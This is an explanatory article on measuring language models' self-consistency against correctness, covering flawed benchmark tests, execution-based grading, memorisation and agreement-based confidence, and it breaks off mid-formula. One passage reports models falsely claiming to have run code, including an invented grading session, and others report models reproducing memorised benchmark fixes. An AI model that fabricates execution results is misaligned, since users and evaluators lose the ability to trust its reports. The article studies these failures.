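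Faults in checking answers can distort a measure of self-consistency as well as lower the score. A model that answers 0.028672 five times is consistent and right, but an exact-match checker would record five identical mistakes, as if the model had repeated a real error. If the model writes the decimal once and the equivalent fraction the next time, comparing the text would record a false contradiction. Gupta and Joshi report a correlation of 0.53 among a checker's failures on eight replies to the same question, although the difficulty of the questions may explain part of it.

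### Three meanings of "executed code"

When researchers say they executed code, they may have run a fixed program, a set of tests, or a program that the model wrote, and each provides different evidence.

Running a fixed program in the specified runtime establishes what it returns on a given input. For example, print(17 * 24) prints 408, and nothing else about the question needs interpreting. Tests of code-output tracing rely on this.

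A test suite is a collection of checks that a program must pass. It usually covers only some of the inputs the program should handle, so it only partly specifies the task. Suppose a model has to write a function that doubles a number, and the only test is that 2 becomes 4. A function that adds 2 also passes, and so does one that squares its input. Gupta and Joshi report that using 80 times as many tests on HumanEval lowered measured success rates by up to 28.9%. But more tests don't always make the results more accurate. On MBPP, another set of programming tasks, only about half of the programs that passed the original tests but failed an extended set were wrong.

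Running a program that the model wrote shows what the program does, but not whether it answers the question. For example, a model asked for 17 × 24 plus ten might write 17 * (24 + 10). The interpreter, the software that runs the code, will correctly evaluate that expression as 578 every time, but the answer to the question is 418.

### Tests that reject correct work

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from open-source Python projects, each based on an issue that a programmer has already fixed. The model receives the issue description and the project's code from before the fix, and has to change the code without access to the tests used to grade its changes. OpenAI created this set in 2024 after finding faults in the original SWE-bench, including tests that could fail because of the operating system or the version of Python. Three software engineers independently reviewed each of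 1,699 candidate problems.

That review missed many faults. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem. They found that 59.4% of the problems had flaws in the tests or description serious enough to make them extremely difficult or impossible to solve.

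In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required a particular way of writing the solution. In one problem, the task is to make a code-diagramming tool take account of Python's type hints. The tests import a function named get_annotation, which the description never mentions, so a working solution that uses a different name fails before the tests run.

In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description didn't specify. For example, the original fix for one problem corrected three faults in the function nthroot_mod. The tests cover all three, but the description mentions only one. Models often fixed that fault but failed the tests for the other two. The remaining 5.1% had miscellaneous flaws.

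The 59.4% figure applies only to the problems OpenAI chose because a strong model often failed them. It represents 82 problems, so at least 16.4% of the benchmark's 500 problems are flawed. Choosing problems this way is good for finding tests that are too strict, but it tends to miss tests that are too lenient, because those let wrong programs pass.

OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement but withdrew the recommendation after a later audit. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. Some tests are too strict, while others cover so little of the requested feature that incomplete fixes can pass. Human reviewers chose low coverage as the most common problem for 9.4% of the tasks, compared with 4.1% for OpenAI's automated review.

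If a model writes five programs for the type-hint problem and all five fail at the import, we can't tell from the tests alone whether it repeated a mistake or solved the problem five times.

### Running the programs that models write

In *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*, Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026) ran the programs that models wrote for 436 textbook problems about the atmosphere. In one problem, the model has to find the concentration of sulphur dioxide over a city from the city's dimensions, the wind speed and the emissions of the gas. The model has to write a Python function called solve() that calculates the answer.

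The researchers ran each function with a ten-second limit and accepted values within 5% of the reference. If a problem required several quantities, all had to be right. A model had up to five attempts to produce a program that ran, but it could not try again if that program gave a wrong answer.

They tested nine models, seven of them both with and without reasoning, a setting that makes the model work through a problem at length before answering. Average accuracy over three runs ranged from 41.1% for Qwen-2.5-72B to 97.6% for GPT-5.5 with reasoning. In six of these configurations, the models also answered the problems in prose and did the arithmetic themselves.

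| Configuration | Program executed (%) | Prose answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, reasoning | 97.6 | 95.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash, reasoning | 91.1 | 90.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 90.8 | 88.1 |
| Qwen-3.6-27B, reasoning | 88.5 | 85.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 81.7 | 83.1 |
| Qwen-3.6-27B | 79.4 | 80.3 |

Leaving the arithmetic to an interpreter changed accuracy by three points at most, and two configurations did slightly worse, so most of the mistakes were probably in how the models set up the calculation. One problem was to calculate the flow of water vapour near a droplet. The relevant law has a minus sign because vapour moves towards lower concentrations. Qwen-3.6-27B wrote the law correctly in a comment, added that it would take the magnitude, and then left the minus sign out of its code. The interpreter multiplied correctly, but the answer had the wrong sign.

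The reference answers also came from programs. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the programs from the problem text alone, and models from two other developers had to reach the same values independently. The researchers compared these values with the textbook's answer when there was one, and otherwise relied on the three models' agreement. An expert then reworked every calculation. Anyone can rerun a reference program to confirm its result, but confidence in its method depends on the textbook, the other models and the expert.

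The expert and the textbook matter because the models sometimes gave the same wrong answer. On a problem about effective gravity, 27 of 48 runs returned the same wrong value. A majority vote would have made that value the reference answer, which is one reason Ran and colleagues used the textbook's answers where they could.

Published answers can be wrong too. The researchers audited AtmosSci-Bench, a multiple-choice benchmark in the same field, and judged 19 of its 67 question templates defective. Removing them raised accuracy by 6 to 18 points when models calculated the answer, but by only 2 to 6 points when they chose from four options. A model whose result isn't among the options can still pick the nearest one, so a faulty answer key lowers multiple-choice scores less.

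Executing the program also protects the score from false claims in the reply. Ran and colleagues found ten replies in which a model falsely claimed to have run code. In one, ClimateGPT-70B followed its program with an invented grading session that gave the answer as 1,500,000. The program actually returned 0.000005, which was correct, so the reply passed. All ten replies came from smaller models. The researchers searched only for telltale wording, so they may have missed others.

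The two highest scores, from GPT-5.5 and Gemini-3.1-Pro, call for some caution because both models also helped to check the reference answers. A problem without a textbook answer could enter the benchmark only if these models solved it, which favours them. The benchmark also leaves out open-ended problems and those with several valid answers.

### Memorised answers and fresh questions

A model may get a question right because its training data contained the answer. It can then repeat that answer every time, so it looks consistent and correct without working anything out.

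OpenAI found evidence of this in SWE-bench Verified. Given a short extract from one task, GPT-5.2 reproduced the exact code that programmers used to fix the problem. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of another task's description and solution from its identification number alone. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called edit_only, which wasn't in the description, and the model's reasoning trace included the software version that introduced it.

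A generator can limit this by drawing new numbers for every test. There are 8.1 × 10¹⁵ ways to choose two eight-digit numbers, far too many for training data to contain all their products. Exact arithmetic gives the reference answer for any pair with very little computation. But drawing new numbers doesn't fix faults in the generator, so an ambiguous template will keep producing ambiguous questions.

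Ran and colleagues took 346 of their problems and made five new versions of each by changing the numbers and recalculating the answers. If the models had relied on memorised answers, they should have done worse on the new versions. None of the 16 configurations showed a statistically significant drop, although the test could have missed a difference of less than about two points. Of 10,430 failed attempts at the new versions, 173 gave the answer to the original problem. On one problem, twelve models returned the original answer of 680.5 even though the correct answer was now 741.3.

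Changing the numbers in a problem does not prevent a model from reusing a memorised method. To test for this, the researchers changed one condition in each of 67 problems so that the usual method no longer applied. When a model had solved the original problem, its failure rate on the altered version ranged from 3% for the strongest configuration to 36% for the weakest. On one altered problem, seven of nine configurations returned the wrong value that the usual method would give.

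### Models that can run code

When a model can run code during a test, it no longer has to do the calculation itself. *Evaluating Prompting and Execution-Based Methods for Deterministic Computation in LLMs* measured the difference this makes for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, on two tasks: counting the zeros and ones in strings of 80 to 120 digits, and finding the longest unbroken run of a given character.

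| Method | Counting zeros and ones (%) | Longest run (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Model answers directly | 54 | 42 |
| Vote over five answers | 73 | 47 |
| Model writes a program, which is then run | 100 | 100 |

The gap is large, though the samples are small (30 strings per task for the vote and 50 for the other methods). To count directly, the model has to keep track of about a hundred digits without a mistake, whereas to write the program it only has to know how to describe the count in code. The perfect score shows that the model can write the program, but the 54% is a better guide to whether it can count.

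When a model runs code, agreement between its samples shows that the programs are equivalent, not that the model can calculate reliably. Five correct programs for the same count must agree because the interpreter does the counting, and five samples that contain 17 * (24 + 10) will all return 578. A tester who wants to measure the model's own calculation has to turn the code tools off.

A model may also fail to write a working program. Qwen-3.5-9B scored 63.4% on the atmospheric problems when it could explain its reasoning before writing the program, but 52.7% when it had to write only code. The average number of problems per run for which it never produced a working program rose from 2 to 37. In one such case, the formulas were all correct, but the model had left out the default values that solve() needed to run.

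## Scoring agreement and correctness together

When the right answers are known, a tester can sort the items in a self-consistency test into four groups, by whether the model's answers agree and whether they are right. The agreement rate and accuracy each combine a different pair of groups, so neither shows how many answers are both consistent and wrong.

### The four cells

Suppose a tester asks a model 200 multiplication questions, each once in digits and once in words, and computes the exact answers. The model answers 120 questions correctly in both forms and gives the same wrong answer twice on 20. Its two answers differ on the other 60, and on 40 of those it answers the digit form correctly.

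| | First answer right | First answer wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers agree | 120 | 20 | 140 |
| Answers disagree | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Total | 160 | 40 | 200 |

Four measures follow from these counts.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 140 / 200 | 70% |
| Accuracy in the first form | 160 / 200 | 80% |
| Error rate among consistent answers | 20 / 140 | 14% |
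| Share of first-form errors that the check misses | 20 / 40 | 50% |

The error rate among consistent answers matters to someone who plans to accept every answer that passes the check. Here that policy would lower the error rate from 20% to 14% but discard 60 answers, 40 of them right. The share of errors that the check misses matters to someone who uses disagreement to find mistakes, and here that share is half.

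The agreement rate and accuracy alone don't determine the other two measures. A model with 70% agreement and 80% accuracy on 200 questions could have no consistent errors, if its 40 wrong answers all fell among the disagreements. If all 40 were consistent instead, the check would miss every error and 29% of the consistent answers would be wrong.

The tester also has to define what counts as correct. The model in the example scores 80% on the first form but only 60% if both answers must be right. On the second form it scores between 60% and 70%, depending on how many of the 20 items in the bottom right cell it answered correctly the second time.

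### Repeated answers and the majority

With more than two answers per question, agreement can be partial. If a model answers a question K times, its agreement C is the share of answers that match the majority answer, and its sample accuracy A is the share that are right. Majority correctness, M, is 1 if the majority answer is right and 0 otherwise. The average of M over many questions is the accuracy of a system that always returns the majority answer.

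Suppose a model answers 17 × 24 five times and gives 408, 408, 398, 408 and 418. The share of answers that match the most common one (C) and the share that are correct (A) are both 0.6, and M is 1 because the most common answer is correct. If the model had answered 398 three times and 408 twice, C would still be 0.6, but A would be 0.4 and M would be 0. To fill in the four cells, the tester picks a threshold, such as C ≥ 0.8, and counts every question that meets it as consistent.

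Majority correctness depends on how the wrong answers are spread as well as on how many there are. *Which Answers Agree?* (Gui, Chen and Shen, 2026) gives the example of 20 stored replies to one question, eight of them right. Nine replies are drawn at random and put to a vote, with ties broken at random. The vote is right 20.5% of the time if the 12 wrong replies all give the same answer, and 97.8% of the time if they all give different answers. A log that only marked each reply right or wrong would be identical in both cases, so a tester who wants to study voting or agreement has to keep the answers themselves, or at least a count of each distinct answer.

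Some replies contain no answer that a script can read, perhaps because the model ran out of space or didn't follow the requested format. The script can treat such a reply as an abstention, which uses up a sample but adds no vote, or it can give all such replies one label, such as "invalid", which makes them count as votes for the same wrong answer. Gui and colleagues compared the two rules on stored outputs from several benchmarks. The choice of rule changed voting accuracy by at most 0.30 percentage points where unreadable replies were rare, but by up to 49.11 points in a collection where 22.64% of the replies were unreadable.

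The same choice distorts an agreement rate. Suppose that on 10 of the 20 items where the model in the example was "wrong in agreement", both replies were unreadable. If the tester sets those items aside, the error rate among consistent answers falls from 14% to 8% (10 of 130), and the share of errors missed falls from a half to a third. The unreadable items still need reporting, but they are failures to answer and don't show whether the model repeats its mistakes.

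### How often an unchanged model agrees with itself

The rewording may not have caused all 60 disagreements in the example, because random sampling also causes some. If repeating the first form produced the same answer on 85% of items, the tester should expect about 30 disagreements without any rewording.

In *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, Kaplan (2026) measured this baseline to test whether methods that make models cheaper to run also make them worse. He sampled the unmodified Qwen2.5-7B twice on each prompt at temperature 0.7. The two samples reached the same outcome on all 40 arithmetic word problems, but on only 31 of 40 harder items. The harder items were 27 maths problems with computed answers and 13 programming tasks with hidden tests.

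When Kaplan stored the model's weights at 3-bit precision instead of the usual 16, the compressed model's outcome differed from the original's on 13 of the 40 hard items. The unmodified model had already differed from itself on nine in the baseline comparison, so the compression can't be assumed to have caused all 13 differences.

"Same outcome" here means that both samples passed the checker or both failed it, so two different wrong answers count as a match. This inflates the agreement scores of weak models, because a model that nearly always fails will nearly always reach the same outcome. Llama-3.1-8B matched itself on 36 of the 40 hard items, more than Qwen did, but it solved only 11 of them in the first sample, compared with Qwen's 27. Comparing the answers themselves avoids this problem.

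### An audit of agreement as a confidence score

Some systems treat agreement among a model's samples as a measure of confidence. They accept an answer if enough samples agree, and otherwise pass the question to a person or a more expensive model. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) tested how well this works, using 265,000 samples collected by 53 students in a graduate computer science course.

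The students used three OpenAI models: GPT-4.1 nano, GPT-4.1 mini and the full GPT-4.1. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions with four options each, and from AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Each student compared two set-ups on the same questions, drawing 50 samples per question at temperature 1. One group compared nano with mini, another compared mini with the full model, and a third compared mini answering directly with mini asked to reason step by step. Three comparisons of two set-ups on two benchmarks gave twelve sets of results.

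Ding measured the rank correlation between agreement (C) and majority correctness (M), which is 0 if more consistent answers are no more likely to be right. It was positive in all twelve sets but modest, from 0.20 to 0.59. It was generally higher on AIME, where a wrong answer can be any of hundreds of numbers, than on GPQA, where each question has only three wrong options.

The table gives the GPQA results in percentages. Each item is one student's set of 50 samples on one question, and the last column is calculated from the three before it.

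| Model | Mean agreement | Majority answer right | Items with C ≥ 0.8 | Wrong among those | Share of all errors found among those |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 76 | 40 | 50 | 50 | 42 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 82 | 52 | 62 | 36 | 47 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, step by step | 79 | 58 | 59 | 28 | 39 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89 | 48 | 77 | 48 | 71 |

GPT-4.1's samples agreed with one another more than the other models' samples did, but its majority answers were right slightly less often than mini's on the same questions. When at least 80% of its samples agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. A system that accepted those answers would have accepted about 71% of the model's errors. Agreement was still somewhat informative, since the majority answer was wrong on about 65% of the remaining questions. The difference was much larger for mini, whose majority answers were wrong 36% of the time at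 or above the 80% threshold and about 68% of the time below it.

Many of these errors recurred across separate sets of samples. On 28% of the GPQA questions given to GPT-4.1, every student who ran the question got a confidently wrong result, which Ding defines as agreement of at least 80% with no more than 30% of samples correct. The students wrote their own prompts, so these errors persisted across different wordings as well as repeated sampling.

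Some of the models' self-agreement came from the position of the answer options rather than their scientific content, because a model that favors certain positions will repeat its answer as long as the order stays the same. Ding shuffled the options for 48 of the questions and checked whether the models still chose the same content. GPT-4.1's majority answer kept the same content across the shuffles on 56% of questions, and mini's did on only 35%. Both models chose option D less often than chance would predict, whatever it contained.

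A smaller test of three of Anthropic's Claude models, with ten samples per question, showed a similar pattern. Claude Opus 4.7 was the most self-consistent, but 36% of its high-agreement answers were wrong, compared with 20% for the mid-sized Claude Sonnet 4.6. When Sonnet and GPT-4.1 both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option in 10 of 14 cases, about twice the rate expected by chance.

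Ding did find agreement useful for deciding when to stop sampling. Stopping once the samples had clearly converged reduced the number of samples by 60% without increasing the error rate. Sending low-agreement questions from smaller models to GPT-4.1 worked badly, because GPT-4.1 was more confident than mini but no more accurate. The best version of that arrangement was right 36% of the time, compared with 40% when mini answered everything.

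The 48% may be too high, by an amount nobody has measured, because the answer keys were written by people rather than computed, and some look wrong. On one GPQA question the key gives B, but GPT-4.1 and all three Claude models answered D. The students may also have shared code, and they didn't record which versions of the models they used. Ding therefore repeated the main comparison on 48 questions, using recorded model versions from April 2025. GPT-4.1 was again more self-consistent than mini (89% against 82%) and no more accurate. The main audit shows that high agreement can coexist with a high error rate on hard questions. But none of these models is among the strongest today, and the main audit didn't include models trained to reason at length before answering, so the 48% shouldn't be applied to newer models.

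### Models that approve their own work

In the audit, the model answered the same question many times. A model that writes something and then judges it can also be consistent and wrong. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, measured how often ten models approved their own output, using 491 concepts such as Bayes' rule and drug interactions. In one test, the model gives an example of a concept and then judges whether the example is valid. In another, it rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes correct, then answers the rewritten question.

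Some of these tests are easier to pass by luck than others, so the researchers corrected for chance. If Ĉ is the observed agreement rate and p is the rate expected from guessing, the corrected score is

(Ĉ − p) / (1 − p),

which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect agreement. A model that agrees with itself on 80% of yes-or-no judgements scores 0.6, because guessing would give 50%. The correction can matter a great deal when a tester compares tests with different numbers of options.

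To relate consistency to correctness, Mancoridis and Hitzig used a separate collection of medical cases in which physicians had confirmed that language models made mistakes. They recorded how often each model repeated those mistakes and grouped the results into 440 combinations of model and medical concept. The more self-consistent models repeated more of the mistakes, even after the researchers adjusted for scores on ordinary medical exam questions. In their statistical model, a 0.1 increase in corrected agreement went with roughly 12% higher odds of repeating a mistake (p = 0.036).

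The association holds only between models. When the researchers compared each model only with itself, its consistency on a concept did not predict its mistakes on that concept (p = 0.66). The evidence is therefore limited to differences among ten models, which may differ in many other ways. Leaving out one of the twelve tests, in which a model judges an answer backed by incomplete reasoning, also weakened the association considerably.

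A model that tends to say yes will also look consistent, because it will approve its own work even if it doesn't apply any concept steadily. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they haven't fully separated this tendency from consistency. Their study is a good reason not to choose a model for its self-consistency alone. But because it measures consistency and mistakes on different items, its results can't be used to fill in the four cells, and they don't show how often a model approves a wrong answer.

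### Correct rules and wrong answers

With computed answers, researchers can study what a model does when one of its outputs is known to be right. Beger, Yi and Mitchell did this in *PotARCin* (2026) with ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles made of coloured grids. The solver sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns each input into its output, and applies it to a new grid. Beger and colleagues asked five models to write the rule as a Python program. In separate conversations, they also asked the models to judge whether given pairs followed the rule, make up a new pair, and find an input that would produce a given output.

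The researchers then selected the cases where the model's program worked on all of the puzzle's examples, and ran the program to see whether it agreed with the model's other answers. It agreed with 99.1% of the answers that were right and only 21.1% of those that were wrong. On 50 new puzzles that the team wrote, the figures were 94.0% and 17.1%.

Beger and colleagues take this as evidence that models often contradict a rule they have stated correctly. They often do, but the two percentages measure this poorly. A program that computes exactly the intended rule agrees with every right answer and no wrong one, so the figures would be 100% and 0% however often the model answered wrongly. The 21.1% comes from programs that passed the puzzle's few examples but differed from the intended rule on other grids. In those cases the program and the answer may share an error.

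The more informative number is how often a model made a mistake after writing a working program. The rates below come from adding up the study's counts for the five models on ARC-AGI-1.

| Task | Answers checked | Wrong despite a working program |
|---|---|---|
| Judge whether a pair follows the rule | 14,730 | 7% |
| Make up a new pair | 2,948 | 16% |
| Find an input for a given output | 2,948 | 10% |

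These are mostly lapses by a model that had worked out the rule at least once. Comparing each answer with the program's would have exposed about four in five of them. Without the selection step, a tester couldn't rely on that comparison, because a disagreement might equally mean that the program was wrong.

The study also shows that a model's score can stay stable even when its answers change between runs. GPT-5.4 passed all five of the benchmark's tests on 185 of the 400 puzzles in one run and 188 in the next, but it passed only 146 puzzles in both runs.

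### Coding agents that fail the same way every time

A coding agent is a model that can read files, run commands and edit a program by itself. In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) gave four such agents 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, five times each, and recorded whether the agent submitted a change to the code (a patch) and whether the patch passed the project's tests. He borrows two terms from measurement theory, in which a measure is reliable if it gives the same result when repeated and valid if it reflects what it is supposed to measure. Crossing reliability with validity gives a version of the four-cell table. Its consistent and wrong cell holds the tasks where an agent submitted a patch on all five runs and failed the tests on all five.

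| Model | Runs with a patch submitted | Runs that passed the tests | Tasks with five submissions and five failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 97% | 65% | 7 of 50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70% | 50% | 4 of 50 |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 44% | 19 of 50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99% | 18% | 33 of 50 |

Ranking the agents only by whether they finished would put GPT-5 first and Gemini last, although Gemini solved more tasks than GPT-5. When Gemini failed, it often submitted nothing, which is visible without running a test.

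Submitting five patches is weaker evidence of consistency than giving the same answer five times, so Mehta also compared the patches. GPT-5's failed patches for the same task had an average text overlap of 0.27, compared with 0.01 for patches from different tasks. He concludes that the agent misreads the task in the same way each time. In one example that supports this well, the task required removing a few lines that converted data to the wrong type, but on all five runs Claude left the conversion in place and added a warning about it. The averages are less convincing, because any two patches for the same task will share file names and nearby code, and patches with an overlap of 0.27 can still differ substantially.

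The tests may also be at fault. At the minimum flaw rate that OpenAI's audit found in SWE-bench Verified, about eight of 50 randomly chosen tasks would be flawed, and Mehta's tasks include eight that no model ever solved. He didn't choose his tasks at random, and nobody has checked whether those eight are flawed, but some of the five-out-of-five failures could be correct patches that the tests rejected every time.

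### What agreement adds once the answers are known

A tester who already knows which answers are right doesn't need to measure consistency to rank models by accuracy. The four-cell table has two other uses, for which accuracy alone is not enough.

One use of scoring agreement and correctness together is to separate lapses from stable misconceptions, which an accuracy score counts the same way. The model in the 200-item example made 40 errors on the first form. On 20 of them it gave a different answer when asked again, so a fixed belief doesn't explain those errors, and more samples or a vote might help. On the other 20 it repeated the mistake, and a vote would probably return the same wrong answer.

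In Mehta's results, GPT-5 failed 139 of its 250 runs. Of these, 95 were on the 19 tasks it never solved in five attempts, and 44 were on tasks it solved at least once. Taking the best of three attempts would raise its score from 44% to 58% if something could pick out the successful one, but it would not help with those 19 tasks. Asking GPT-5 to explain its understanding of the bug before editing any code raised its success rate only from 44.4% to 46.0%.

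Two answers are too few to reliably distinguish a misconception from a random error. A model that picks at random between two wrong answers will repeat itself half the time, and a tester who asks only twice will record those repeats as misconceptions. More samples help. Varying the wording also helps, because an error can be stable under one wording and disappear under another.

The other use is to learn how well the consistency check indicates correctness on questions without an answer key. The table gives the two repeat rates needed for Bayes' rule. In the example, the model repeated 120 of its 160 right first answers (75%) and 20 of its 40 wrong ones (50%). For similar questions without a key, the tester can estimate that an answer the model repeats has about an 86% chance of being right. This estimate may not hold for other subjects, and Ding's results show that it can change between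 models from the same company.

### Agreement as a training reward

Agreement can also be used to train a model. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. The reward usually depends on known right answers. If it depends on agreement instead, the model can train on questions that nobody has answered.

Uscidda, Tintore Gazulla and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Interrogation*, tried this on questions about the positions of objects in photographs, such as whether object A is to the left of object B. They changed the photograph or the question in ways that have a known effect on the answer. Flipping the image horizontally or swapping A and B in the question reverses the answer. Cropping the image without removing either object leaves the answer unchanged. The reward is 1 if the model's answers before and after the change match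 the known effect, and 0 if they don't.

Some of the transformations reverse the answer, so a model can't earn the full reward by always saying "True".

Random guessing is harder to rule out, because on true-or-false questions a guesser satisfies the relation half the time. Uscidda and colleagues reduce the reward for guessing by sampling several answers to each version of the question and pairing them across versions so that as few pairs as possible are consistent. With K answers to each version, a guesser's average reward is then about 1/√(πK), or 0.14 for K = 16.

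The researchers report that training on consistency alone came close to the accuracy of training with known answers on four tasks: left and right, depth, size, and relative distance. The gains also carried over between tasks and between indoor and outdoor scenes. They think the models could already do much of the spatial reasoning but applied it unevenly, and that rewarding consistency brought out this ability.

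One objection to the method is that the reward is computed without comparing the answers to the photograph. A model that always swapped left and right would satisfy every relation in the example and earn the full reward with every answer wrong. The strict pairing does not prevent this, because it penalises variation and this model makes the same mistake every time.

Suppose the model gives ten answers to each version of a question, seven right and three wrong. The strictest pairing matches the three wrong answers to each version with right answers to the other, which leaves four pairs that agree, all of them right. The wrong answers get no reward, so training pushes the model towards the right answer. If seven of the ten answers are wrong instead, the four pairs that agree are all wrong, and training pushes the model towards the mistake.

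Consistency training should therefore improve accuracy on questions the model usually gets right before training and reduce it on questions the model usually gets wrong. The models in the spatial tests may have been usually right before training.

Training of this kind also makes the consistency check less useful. Suppose it worked perfectly on the 200-item example, so that the model always gave the same answer to both forms. If the model kept its first answer on each of the 60 items where its answers had disagreed, accuracy would stay at 80% while agreement rose from 70% to 100%. If it settled on the right answer for all 60, accuracy would reach 90%. In both cases, the model would give the same wrong answer to both forms of every item it still got wrong, so the check would miss all the remaining errors.

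## What arithmetic can validate

Arithmetic works well for testing models against known answers because a tester can write as many new questions as needed and compute the exact answer to each. The tester can also make the questions gradually harder by adding digits or operations, find the point where a model's answers stop being right, and see whether they stop agreeing with each other at the same point.

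Arithmetic problems can also have many possible answers. The product of two four-digit numbers has seven or eight digits, so if several samples give the same wrong product, they probably share an error rather than match by chance.

Arithmetic has many exact consistency relations besides doubling. Swapping two factors leaves their product unchanged, splitting a factor into a sum gives two products that add up to the original product, and dividing the product by one factor returns the other. Each relation catches different mistakes, so the choice of relation matters, but Song's arithmetic problems used only a multiple and a fixed shift.

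### A model that drops its carries

To multiply 47 by 36 on paper, one multiplies 47 by 6 and by 30, then adds the two partial products: 282 + 1410 = 1692. To find 47 × 6, one multiplies 7 by 6 to get 42, writes the 2, carries the 4, and adds it to 4 × 6.

Suppose a model multiplies the first number by each digit of the second in this way but drops every carry within a partial product. For 47 × 6 it writes 2, then 24, and gets 242 instead of 282. For 47 × 3 it writes 1, then 12, and gets 121 instead of 141, which makes 1210 for 47 × 30. Its total is 1452, which is 240 too low. The table shows how the same model would answer related questions.

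| Relation | New question | Answer that fits 1452 | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order | 36 × 47 | 1452 | 1452 |
| Scaling by ten | 470 × 36 | 14,520 | 14,520 |
| One more in a factor | 47 × 37 | 1452 + 47 = 1499 | 1499 |
| Splitting 36 | 47 × 30 and 47 × 6 | total of 1452 | 1210 + 242 = 1452 |
| Splitting 47 | 40 × 36 and 7 × 36 | total of 1452 | 1440 + 252 = 1692 |
| Doubling a factor | 94 × 36 | 2904 | 3264 |

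The first four checks pass and the last two fail. Splitting 47 exposes the mistake because neither of the new questions involves a carry within a partial product. Splitting 36 can't expose it, because the model already splits the problem that way.

The order check passes by luck because the model loses a carried 2 in both orders, from 7 × 3 = 21 in one and from 6 × 4 = 24 in the other. If it multiplied 47 by 26 instead, those two carries would differ, and it would get 1082 in one order and 982 in the other (the right answer is 1222). A relation is most useful when it makes the model do different steps.

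Dividing 1452 by 36 checks the answer against 47, a number that appears in the question. Correct division gives 40 with a remainder of 12, which exposes the error. But if the model repeats its multiplication error while dividing, it will take 36 × 4 to be 124 and 36 × 7 to be 212. Long division then subtracts 124 from 145 to leave 21, brings down the 2 to make 212, and subtracts 212 to leave 0, so the result is exactly 47 and the check passes.

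A tester can avoid this by doing the division by machine, but computing 47 × 36 by machine is just as easy. The computed answer, 1692, shows that 1452 is wrong. It also identifies the correct total in the disagreement over splitting 47, which the relation alone couldn't do.

### Two tests from 2023

Chen, Phang and colleagues (2023) applied a similar idea to questions with several steps in *Two Failures of Self-Consistency in the Multi-Step Reasoning of LLMs*. In one of their examples, 2 × 3 + 4, the tester asks the model for 2 × 3, replaces that part with the model's answer, and asks both the original question and the new one. If the model answers 6 for 2 × 3, it should give the same answer to "2 × 3 + 4" and "6 + 4". Chen and colleagues call this compositional consistency.

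Let p be the smaller question, f(p′, p) the full question that contains it, and g the model's answer. With ~ meaning "is equivalent to", the definition has two conditions:

p ~ g(p) and g(f(p′, p)) ~ g(f(p′, g(p))).

The first condition requires the answer to the smaller question to be right, so the definition already depends partly on correctness.

| Answer to 2 × 3 | Answer to 2 × 3 + 4 | Answer after substitution | Classification |
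|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 | 6 + 4 → 10 | consistent |
| 6 | 11 | 6 + 4 → 11 | consistent |
| 6 | 11 | 6 + 4 → 10 | inconsistent |
| 7 | 11 | 7 + 4 → 11 | inconsistent |
| 7 | 10 | 7 + 4 → 11 | left out |

In the fourth row, the model's three answers agree with each other and share one error, but the definition classes them as inconsistent. In the second row, both final answers are wrong, but the model counts as consistent. A compositional consistency rate therefore mixes agreement with correctness, and it can't be used to fill in the four cells of the table that crosses agreement with correctness.

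The other failure in the title is that models predict their own output poorly. Chen and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-3 models the start of a text and five possible continuations, one of them written by the model being tested. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. The largest model was right 26% to 31% of the time on Wikipedia text and 30% to 37% on everyday dialogue, while the smaller ones did about as well as guessing. The researchers found poor consistency of both kinds in models from the GPT-3 and GPT-4 families, which are now several generations old.

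*Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models* (2023) compared models' answers with their judgements of those answers and found low consistency even in the best models of the time. The researchers then fine-tuned models to be more consistent, without using any labelled data. This worked on six tasks and also improved the models' answers, their judgements or both. Like dividing back, the check misses errors that a model repeats when it verifies, so a model that drops carries in both steps will approve 1452.

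*Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) studies inconsistency in another simple task, reasoning about low-dimensional space, and proposes metrics to quantify it and algorithms to repair it. It also cites a 2024 finding by Huang and colleagues that models fail to correct their own reasoning errors without outside feedback.

### Five matching answers and a miscounted sign

*Quantifying Consistency in LLM Logical Reasoning via Structural Uncertainty* (Chaudhury, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes an arithmetic question on which Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeated a mistake even while checking its work. The question nests −(−500) × 200, which is 100,000, inside six more minus signs and then adds 1. The six minus signs cancel out, so the answer is 100,001. The model answered −99,999 all five times.

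Each of the five prompts asked for a different style of reasoning. Most of the replies treated the number of outer minus signs as odd. One of them rechecked every step and repeated the miscount. Another reply corrected its count to six but had already misread the inner product as −100,000. Although a huge range of answers was possible, these two different mistakes gave the same wrong answer because a sign error can only turn 100,000 into −100,000.

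The number of digits was also a poor guide to difficulty. Another question in the paper has a 14-digit answer and six outer minus signs too, and the same model answered it correctly all five times.

Chaudhury and colleagues look for trouble of this kind by asking the model to rank its own solutions. In each of five trials, the model compares four pairs chosen so that every solution is linked to the others. A statistical procedure turns these preferences into a list of weights π⁽ᵐ⁾ that add up to one, with more weight on the solutions the model prefers. Ranking instability over M trials is then

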